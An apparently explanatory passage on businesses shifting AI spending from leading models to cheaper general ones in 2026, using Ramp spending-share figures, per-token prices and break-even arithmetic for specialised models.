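In late summer 2026, businesses moved some of their AI spending from the most capable models to cheaper ones. The newsletter Big Technology cites figures from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, showing that leading models' share of AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August to 45% at the start of September. One reason is the difference in price. For a million tokens of input, OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-6 Astra and Meta charges $1.25 for Muse Spark. For a million tokens of output, the prices are $50 and $4.25.

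The cheaper models are general too, so the shift to them isn't a win for specialised systems. Muse Spark, for example, runs a personal assistant. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the shift to competition from other American models. The figures group models by how advanced they are, not by how many tasks they can do, so we can't tell from them whether buyers want narrower systems. They also cover only one month, and Big Technology notes that the ratio has moved back and forth before.

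A share of spending is also a poor measure of use, because it depends on prices. If the leading models' prices had fallen by 27% and usage had stayed the same, their share of spending would still have fallen from 53% to 45%. Large price cuts came later in September. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the cost of two models for its top business customers, and that Anthropic said its new Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

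The shift does help specialists in one way, because more companies now use routers to send easy requests to cheap models, and these routers can send requests to specialists just as well.

Cheaper general models also reduce the savings from using a specialised one. In the earlier example, a $50,000 specialised model saved $0.009 per use and broke even after about 5.6 million uses. If the company can switch to a general model at an eighth of the price, as with Muse Spark's input tokens, the saving falls to $0.00025 per use. The specialised model then needs 200 million uses to break even, unless it also becomes cheaper.
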